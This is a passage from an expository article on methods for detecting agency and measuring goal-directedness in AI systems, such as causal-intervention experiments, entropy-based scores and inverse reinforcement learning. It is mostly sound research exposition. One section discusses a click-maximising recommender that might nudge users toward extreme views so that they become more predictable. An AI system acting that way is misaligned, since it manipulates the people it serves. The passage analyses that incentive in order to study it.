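- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
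- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese placement to the policy is terminal because U has no outgoing arrows to cut. The arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal, because it disappears when position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse stops responding to the cheese placement, because its choice no longer makes a difference.

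The condition on V excludes systems that respond for some other reason. Suppose a cord connects the clockwork mouse to the cheese dispenser, so that the mouse turns left whenever the dispenser is set to the left. The mouse's rule would respond to the cheese placement, but it would do so even if the mouse's movements had no effect on where it ended up, so the arrow would not be terminal.

### From experiments to a game graph

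The full procedure treats the variables and their mechanisms alike at first:

1. Choose two of them, W and V, and fix all the others by intervention.
2. Change W. If V changes under any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, make the cuts described above and mark the arrow if it is terminal.
4. For each terminal edge from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, label V a decision and W a utility. Label all remaining variables as chance events.
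5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them.

Kenton and colleagues call the first two steps *leave-one-out causal discovery*. The first three steps make up their first algorithm, which produces the mechanised graph, and the last two make up their second, which turns it into a *game graph*. Researchers often call such a graph a *causal influence diagram*, especially when it contains only one agent. For the mouse, the procedure labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance event. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

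A third algorithm works in the opposite direction. It takes a game graph and derives which mechanisms the agents' policies should respond to. Someone who has drawn a diagram of a system can use this algorithm to find which experiments would show that the diagram is wrong.

The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. In the forum discussion of his summary of the paper, *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton (2022) roughly estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the procedure as written may also have to try every setting of the other variables for each pair. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms. If each had only two settings, there could be 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. With ten variables and ten mechanisms, there could be 20 × 2¹⁹, or more than ten million. The experimenter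 can stop early if an arrow shows up, but has to run the full set to show that there is no arrow. The agent also has to finish learning before each measurement of its policy.

Algorithms that make more assumptions about the graph could be faster. zac_kenton also suggested merging variables. He expected that this would not change whether the procedure finds any agency, but could change how many agents it finds and which variables it labels as decisions or utilities. He had no results to confirm this.

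### When the procedure gets the right answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct game graph if five assumptions hold:

- **Separate agents:** Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions affect its utilities, and these links connect all of them into one group. No such link connects two different agents.
- **Optimal choices:** After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts the best policy for every situation it could face, given what the other agents do. This implies that agents know about the changes.
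- **Consistent tie-breaking:** An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- **No other adaptation:** Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- **Full control:** The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Real systems will rarely choose optimally after every change. A mouse that learns slowly or sticks to its habits could look like clockwork. Ties are also a practical problem, because any cut that makes the agent's choice irrelevant creates one. A real mouse might then start to wander, and the experimenter could mistake the wandering for a response to the ice.

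The proof relies heavily on the assumption about other adaptation, which directly rules out the procedure labelling something as a decision when it is not one. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms translate adaptive behaviour into the right diagram, but it doesn't independently show that everything that adapts in this way deserves to be called an agent.

Detecting a decision requires weaker conditions than recovering the whole graph. The model has to include the utility or a variable that leads to it, and this variable has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also needs a change that makes a different policy better, and the agent has to be able to respond to that change. But under these weaker conditions, the procedure may produce false positives.

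Kenton and colleagues present two cases where the procedure fails because the agents are not separate in the required sense. In one, a human and a robot share a single utility. The human knows their own preferences, and the robot has to infer them from the human's actions. The procedure produces a mechanised graph that Kenton and colleagues believe is correct, but then assigns all the decisions to one agent. An assistant that fully shared its user's goal would therefore be indistinguishable from the user in the game graph.

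In the other case, an agent's decision doesn't causally affect its own utility. Suppose a manager sets the rate of a bonus that another department pays for, and a worker decides how hard to work before learning this month's rate. The manager cares only about the worker's output. This month's rate comes too late to affect the worker's output, but a policy of paying generous bonuses could get the worker to work harder. The optimality and tie-breaking assumptions exclude agents that use their policies this way. The procedure wrongly labels the manager's decision and utility as chance events. Threats and promises often work the same way, so this gap could matter when several agents interact.

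### Two corrections to earlier analyses

Researchers use game graphs to identify what an AI system has an incentive to influence, but a wrong graph can make the analysis wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss two examples, which they worked out by reasoning about hypothetical experiments.

One is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for agents that learn from rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in private correspondence that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. The critic's goal in that diagram is to make accurate estimates, and neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from its estimates to that goal. By the standard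 analysis, then, the system isn't trying to influence either. This is clearly wrong, because the system as a whole learns to choose actions that bring more reward.

The experiments would reveal the missing agent. If the experimenter changes how the critic arrives at its estimates and holds everything else fixed, the actor changes its policy, so it is an agent too. If the experimenter changes how actions affect the state and holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't respond, because it only follows the critic's estimates. The critic does respond to that change when its rule isn't held fixed. The correct graph therefore has two agents with different goals.

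The standard analysis does not apply to a graph with two agents, and Kenton and colleagues do not supply a replacement, so the correction prevents the wrong conclusion but does not produce the right one. When they use a coarser graph that describes the whole system as a single agent, they get the expected answer, which is that the agent has an incentive to influence both the state and the reward.

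The second example is a system that recommends content. If it maximises clicks, it might nudge users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the causal graph for this design, the recommended content affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions do not affect the reward, so the paper concluded that the system has no incentive to change them.

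Kenton and colleagues argue that this depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers commonly fit them to data about past users, whose clicks partly reflect how earlier recommendations changed their opinions. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the system's policy. The mechanised graph therefore shows a path that the ordinary graph doesn't, from the rule for later opinions, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the policy.

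Kenton and colleagues say that one can interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. The path shows that the policy responds to how recommendations affect people. They say this is necessary for goal-directed influence, but it may not be sufficient, since a policy can respond to people's reactions without gaining anything from changing their opinions. If the predictions come from a source that does not depend on people's reactions, the path disappears and the 2021 conclusion still holds. Kenton and colleagues recommend trusting incentive analyses based on ordinary graphs only when no mechanisms except policies respond to other mechanisms.

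### The answer depends on the variables

The procedure can only label the variables that someone has put into the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines how the thermometer is built, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
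| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

These answers are compatible because they describe the same design process at different levels of detail. But they show that we should use the word "utility" carefully. In the bottom row, the thermometer counts as an end only because the model leaves out what it is for. The cheese might also turn out to be a means if we added the mouse's hunger to the model.

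Leaving too much out of a model can hide an agent completely. If an experimenter records a mouse's choices but neither its position nor the cheese's, the choices become chance events in the model. MacDermott and colleagues describe a model in which a man's only action is to turn on a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in that model, although he can still walk around his garden. A negative result therefore means only that the system didn't adapt to the changes the experimenter tried.

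Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether any system counts as an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices we make beforehand. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal, and they argue that judging each of these conditions requires a prior choice. For example, we can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. To dismiss this goal as trivial, we need a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones. On the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues' point that the result depends on the choice of causal variables. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

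*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The objection seems too strong for the experiments described here. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, once two experimenters agree on the variables and how to change them, whether the mouse adapts is a matter of fact. Experimenters may still disagree about which variables to use, and the experiments can't settle that.

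Kenton and colleagues offer some advice on this choice:

- Include the aspects of the world that matter, either as ends or as means by which the agent could influence something.
- Make sure that it is clear how to measure and how to change each variable and its mechanism.
- Give each variable a set of values that covers every possibility without overlaps.
- Avoid variables that constrain each other by definition, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.
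- State whether each variable is a mechanism or an object-level variable.

They give an example of modellers neglecting the last point. An earlier paper on agents whose actions humans can override drew the agent's policy as if it were an ordinary variable. This made the agent appear able to see whether a human had overridden its action, when it had only adapted its policy to how overrides work in general.

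### Objections and use in practice

The distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables has drawn the most criticism. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, commented on zac_kenton's summary that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into these two kinds, but that physical systems don't come divided this way. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

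Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repeated episodes provide a natural division, as with the algorithm that learns from its rewards. He argued that evolution would have given people other reflexes if the world had worked differently. A reflex therefore gets its agency from evolution, just as a thermostat gets it from its designers. This view is consistent, but it makes the category of agents very broad, since a rock that a plumber picked to fit a pipe would also inherit agency from the plumber. Everitt wanted to develop a narrower concept of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves rather than merely inheriting agency from the process that made them.

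*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, takes up the same problem with the example of a mouse that can tell which side the cheese is on and walks towards it. A modeller can treat the cheese's position as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes or as a mechanism to which its policy responds. The causal structure is the same either way, but the procedure finds an agent only if the modeller treats the position as a mechanism. Repeated episodes help with this choice if the agent learns only between them, but they help less with a person who hears about a change and adapts immediately.

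MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the procedure for giving only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a score for how well a suspected goal predicts behaviour. They consider agents that pursue the goal at every level of competence but otherwise act as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the behaviour than random guessing. A mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. They computed the score for several policies in a small gridworld.

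However, this score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured. On undisturbed shifts, the lamp robot would score as highly for pursuing parcels as the parcel robot does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest that measuring how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely accompany them.

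Nobody appears to have published a run of the full procedure on a real AI system. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as theoretical. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the work of Kenton and colleagues but uses it as a concept, not as an experimental test. Everitt wrote in the forum discussion that the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant to that purpose. The actor-critic and recommender examples partly support him, because thinking through the experiments was enough to expose the mistakes. But in both cases the designers already knew how the system worked. For an unfamiliar system, someone would have to run the experiments. Kenton and colleagues think these would be easiest to automate in software simulations, where experiments take few resources.

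## Does the test work on a trained network that no longer learns?

Engineers usually stop adjusting a network's weights before deploying it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is then generally the training process rather than the finished network. This is awkward for anyone who wants to know what a deployed system is after, because its training is already over.

An experimenter can still give the system a chance to adapt by retraining it under a changed rule, letting it gather experience while its weights stay fixed, or telling it about the change.

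### Retraining

Retraining follows the definition most closely, but the result describes the training process. Suppose engineers rewarded the lamp robot for reaching parcels, and it learned to follow lamps because lamps and parcels were always in the same bay. If an experimenter separates them and retrains the robot with the same reward, it will learn to go to the parcels, and the test will identify reaching a parcel as the utility. That is correct for the training process, whose reward the engineers already knew, but wrong for the original robot, which followed lamps.

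In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) distinguish retraining an agent from applying what it has already learned to a new situation. Their example is doctors, whom we expect to make good decisions under many known changes without retraining.

### Adapting with fixed weights

A network can adapt without changing its weights if its input includes a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, called its *context*. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of such systems, writes the policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where θ is the weights, o the current observation and C the context. As C grows, the network can respond differently to the same observation. An experimenter can treat this changing response as the policy, even though the rule that maps the whole history to an action stays the same.

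Language-model agents can learn a lot this way. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The average success rate was 28.8% without memory of earlier tasks and 49.4% with the best method of keeping past attempts in the context. Updating the weights as well raised it only to 51.6%. In *Zeva* (2026), a robot with a fixed policy also uses the results of its earlier attempts at a task.

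The rules of those four environments stayed the same, but the test for agency requires a response to a changed rule. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) replaced some of the factors that affected the outcome partway through, and reversed the effect of another. Agents noticed the replacements but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and noticed the reversal but missed the replacements in only 4.1%. The missed reversals matter for the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, because making the floor so icy that the mouse usually slips reverses the effect of its choice.

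In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's task the same but changed something that its successful strategy had relied on. They checked that the altered tasks were still solvable. Agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause or revise their strategy. A failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a goal.

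Behaviour can also drift for reasons unrelated to the change, so the experimenter needs a comparison. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) silently changed which tools were reliable in one branch of a session and left them alone in another. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Run and Ding point out that old entries in the context can mislead an agent after a change. Starting a fresh session under the new rule would help show whether this is why an agent failed to adapt.

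### Telling the system

An experimenter can simply tell a language model the new rule. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much stated consequences moved the point at which models switched between choices with tokens at stake. The two most different conditions were a model's own tokens with no added consequence and a person's tokens with money attached. Seven models were more cautious in the second condition, by between 0.27 tokens (Sonnet) and 1.42 tokens (Kimi), while GPT-5.6 showed no clear difference.

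Such a shift could be a response to the wording rather than the consequences. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes a useful control, based on a game in which two players each choose A or B and receive penalty points. If the other player chooses A, a player gets 6 points for choosing A and 10 for choosing B. If the other player chooses B, a player gets no points for choosing A and 2 for choosing B. Multiplying all the penalties by ten leaves A the better choice in both cases, so a player that cares only about the penalties and isn't influenced by how the numbers look should behave the same.

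Some models fail this control. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that as the penalties shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large became less selfish. Both models are old, but the control is easy to run on any newer one. A model might also change its behaviour because it guesses from the message what the experimenter wants to see.

### Goals and habits in animals

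Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats that press a lever for food. A well-trained rat might press because it wants the food or out of habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as those the animal performs with the goal in memory, and notes that they can become habits with practice.

In the 1980s, researchers including Adams and Dickinson began to separate the two with *outcome devaluation*, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of related experiments. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, they pressed it less, unless they had trained for too long.

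The lever delivered nothing during this final test, so the animals could not learn from pressing it that the food was now unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food. The same design could test a network with fixed weights, because it doesn't require the network to learn its task again.

Another method, *contingency degradation*, changes the effect of the action instead. The experimenter delivers the reward whether or not the animal acts. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, animals then act less often, which suggests they keep track of the link between action and outcome.

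Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, tested both the value of an outcome and the effect of an action. Mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same initial training, one group practiced on the final reward schedule for two days and the other for seven.

- **Devaluation:** The mice drank as much as they wanted of one flavour for 45 minutes and then had ten minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. Mice with little practice pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they used to work for than if they had drunk the other one (p < 0.0001). Mice with more practice showed no detectable difference (p = 0.63). There were 27 mice in this test.
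- **Omission:** A drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the timer. The mice with more practice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks. They still pressed more the next day, in a test without drinks.

Manusky and colleagues then temporarily silenced a brain region involved in habits, the dorsolateral striatum. The mice with more practice now responded to both devaluation and omission, so they had kept the ability to act for the sake of the drink despite their earlier failure. A network that fails a similar test might also contain information about a goal that doesn't control its behaviour in that situation.

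These manipulations correspond closely to changes in the experiment with the mouse and the cheese:

| Manipulation | What changes | Equivalent for the mouse and the cheese | Must the animal learn a new effect of its action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | the value of the outcome | making the mouse dislike cheese | no |
| Contingency degradation | the action no longer affects the outcome | letting a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets cheese | yes |
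| Omission | the action has the opposite effect | making the floor so icy that the mouse usually slips | yes |

A network with fixed weights and no memory will not respond to contingency degradation or omission, whatever its goal. It may still respond to devaluation if it can observe something that affects the outcome's value. For example, an experimenter could fully charge the cleaning robot's battery and see whether the robot still goes to the charger. But if the robot had trained with both full and empty batteries, it could have learned a simple reflex to go there when the battery is low. Adams's animals had never pressed the lever for food that made them ill. An experimenter would similarly need to devalue the outcome in a way that the network's training had not already linked to the action.

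A negative result is hard to interpret in animals too. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Manusky and colleagues guarded against this by checking in eight other mice that the animals could tell the flavours apart and drank less of the one they had just consumed. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) says there was no established test that could positively identify a habit. It argues that, besides insensitivity to devaluation, researchers should show that a particular cue triggers a particular response.

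### Scoring a policy as it is

The score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), avoids the problem because it doesn't require the system to adapt. The suspected goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is what the agent observes when making it, and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over situations and actions that occur under π. For each achievable level of average utility, Π_U contains the most random policy that reaches it. The formula takes the accuracy of the policy in Π_U that best predicts the agent's decisions and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing.

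For a single decision, the policies in Π_U choose each option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). The choice is random if β is 0 and almost always the best one if β is large. Suppose the mouse walks towards the cheese 80% of the time when it sees it, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting policy also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The difference is the score of 0.19. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score, because β can also be negative.

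MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a 4-by-10 gridworld, where an agent has to reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, and scored the optimal policy for each size. They also trained a neural network to search for the utility function that gave the policy the highest score.

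| Length of goal area | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those. In the top row, the search found a utility function that scored lower than the actual reward, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

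The score also fell steeply when the policy made mistakes. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the actual reward, but the search found another utility function for which it scored 26.1. So the utility function with the highest score may not be the one that shaped the policy. The score probably fell because the policies in Π_U make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a random move is as likely to be a serious mistake as a minor one.

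MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. If its decisions make no difference to U, every policy achieves the same average utility. The most random of these policies is random guessing, so Π_U contains only that policy and the difference in the formula is zero.

Another of their theorems shows a limit on using the score to tell means from ends. If the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position, the mouse scores at least as highly for position as for cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting the link between position and cheese and letting the mouse adapt, but a fixed policy cannot adapt.

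The score can still distinguish between goals that usually occur together if the experimenter intervenes first, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. On undisturbed shifts, the lamp robot's 98% success rate gives it a score of 0.60 for both parcels and lamps. If a coin toss determines where the parcel goes, the robot's score for parcels drops to 0, while its score for lamps stays at 0.60. The robot doesn't have to learn anything for this to work.

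### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their objections concern goals that the agent cannot reach. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so they say that a wandering mouse can't be distinguished from one looking for cheese. They concede in a footnote that the mouse's MEG is zero, but object that all other behaviours also score zero and are therefore equally goal-directed. This is true but isn't a problem, because a zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. The mouse may still want cheese, and an experimenter can find out by adding some.

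In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The score is zero, because the proof of the zero-score result requires only that every policy achieve the same average utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the result covers this case, because a modeller could still draw the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. But every policy achieves the same average utility however the modeller draws the graph.

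A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes a model's capabilities into account, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it could help with such cases.

Their objection about *granularity* is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or later, or may just want to stop being hungry. However precisely we describe the goal, we can always add another condition. An experimenter can test any one of these distinctions, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but cannot test them all. The same problem appears in the gridworld results, where a narrower goal scored 35.4 with the largest goal area and the actual reward only 18.9. Blocking the nearest squares would show whether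 the policy also heads for the others.

The objection therefore limits how precisely experiments can describe a goal, but it doesn't make the answer subjective. The experimenter chooses which distinctions to test, as with the reference frames of Abel and colleagues, but doesn't choose the result. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on such choices. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the suspected goal is to take the actions it takes, so they think scoring a language model for producing its own text would be uninformative.

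Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same moment. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual calculations fail. Game theory can handle such cases, but it requires assumptions about how the mice reason, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

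This objection is weaker for networks that no longer learn. If the second mouse has a fixed policy, an experimenter can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. The loop also disappears if each mouse can see only the other's previous move. The objection still applies when the other agents are people or systems that keep adapting, because a score measured against their current behaviour may not hold once that behaviour changes.

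Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid these problems. They criticise *probes*, classifiers trained to recognise a goal from a network's internals. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow without representing cheese. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, but the probes did no better than chance.

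The general points are sound, but the experiment is weak evidence against probes. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of probe may have caused the failure. They also probed raw weights, whereas *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for goal-relevant information in a network's activations. If the two groups of networks classify some inputs differently, an experimenter could probably tell them apart by running them on those inputs. If they classify every input the same way, there may be no difference in goals to find.

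Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would prefer to place agents in realistic simulations with other agents and study how their behaviour changes under different constraints, without attributing goals to them. These simulations would also be environment-level experiments. But Rajcic and Søgaard note that the way people use AI agents will keep changing, so a simulation may not match later conditions. To predict what an agent will do then, researchers need a hypothesis about what stays constant in its behaviour, and a goal is one such hypothesis.

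## Can an agent's goal be identified if the experimenter chooses the environments?

Attributing a goal to an agent helps to predict its behaviour in new conditions only if the goal is correct, and observing the agent in one environment is rarely enough to establish that. This is a problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, researchers start from the policy and try to recover the reward function.

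### One environment, many goals

Suppose the cleaning robot works in a flat where the bedroom, hall and kitchen are in a row. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room. It always heads for the kitchen and stays there. Each step in a room brings that room's reward, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. This behaviour is optimal whenever two conditions hold:

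- kitchen ≥ hall. Otherwise the robot would do better to stop in the hall.
- 0.1 × hall + 0.9 × kitchen ≥ bedroom. Otherwise it would do better to stay in the bedroom. The weights reflect one step in the hall followed by all later steps in the kitchen.

Very different rewards meet both conditions:

| Bedroom | Hall | Kitchen | What the robot would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | it cares only about the kitchen |
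| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | it likes the hall too |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | it likes the bedroom, but puts up with the hall to reach the kitchen |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | it doesn't care where it is |

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. For an environment with finitely many states, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when every action a satisfies

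(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy and under action a. The *discount factor* γ is the weight of a reward one step later, here 0.9. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state, so the inequality means that no action leads anywhere better than the policy's choice. If R is zero everywhere, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the all-zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment.

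Ng and Russell preferred candidate rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, this rule would give the hall a reward of 0, even if the robot likes it. The rule produces a definite answer, but that answer comes from the rule rather than from evidence.

### Measuring a goal with gambles

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the experimenter chooses a series of environments and observes the agent's optimal policy in each. The states and their rewards stay the same, but the experimenter can change where each action leads.

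Some ambiguity remains whichever environments the experimenter chooses, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which policy is best. For example, rewards of 0, 0.7 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 5, 12 and 15. Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove it by setting the reward of the worst state to 0 and that of the best to 1. All other ambiguity is *experimental*, meaning that some environment would make agents with the different rewards behave differently.

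They prove that an experimenter who can create any environment can eliminate the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision. For d states, the number of environments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). Their algorithm has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until one is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
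2. **Measure the others with gambles.** In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the two options are about equally attractive.

Suppose the kitchen is the robot's best room, with a value of 1, and the bedroom is its worst, with a value of 0. The hall is worth 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this. A gamble with probability p of the kitchen is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The robot therefore stays in the hall if p is below 0.7 and gambles if it is above. The experimenter always offers the midpoint of the remaining interval:

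| Round | Chance of the kitchen | Robot's choice | Hall's value lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | hall | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | hall | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | hall | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 0.7002 | gamble | 0.6992 and 0.7002 |

Each round halves the interval, so ten rounds reduce it to 1/1024 of its original width. Because both options are permanent, the robot's patience doesn't affect its choice, and it can't be choosing the hall as a route to somewhere else.

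The experimenter can run the gambles for all the states at once. With 100 states, the experimenter needs seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and ten to measure the other 98, or 24 in total. This count assumes the experimenter sees the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits.

### What the gambles take for granted

The search can't detect an indifferent agent. A robot that doesn't care where it is could answer at random, and ten random answers would still produce an interval 1/1024 wide. Amin and Singh accept this, and require their algorithm to succeed only if the agent prefers some states to others. An experimenter could check for indifference by asking extra questions whose answers the earlier ones should predict. A robot that values the hall at 0.7 should always refuse a 30% chance of the kitchen and always accept a 90% chance.

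The agent must also respond correctly to the odds. Suppose a pessimistic robot treats a chance p of the better outcome as if it were p². If it values the hall at 0.49, it will gamble only when p² is above 0.49, or p is above 0.7. In every round of the table, it would behave like a rational robot that values the hall at 0.7.

A different choice of gambles would distinguish this particular pessimist from the rational robot. The first gamble gives an even chance of the kitchen or the hall, and the second gives an 80% chance of the kitchen and a 20% chance of the bedroom. The rational robot values these at 0.85 and 0.80, so it picks the first. The pessimist values them at about 0.62 and 0.64, so it picks the second.

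*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the assumptions behind experiments that identify an agent's goal by changing its environment: the agent observes everything, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can freely design those environments. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Even a rational agent may be wrong about what its actions will lead to, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that uncertainty about an agent's beliefs limits how well its behaviour in new environments can be predicted.

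As in the test for agency, the answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the list of states leaves out the lamps, no reward defined over those states can represent the lamp robot's goal.

### When the experimenter can only build walls

Few experimenters can send an agent to any state with any probability, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The discount factor was 0.8.

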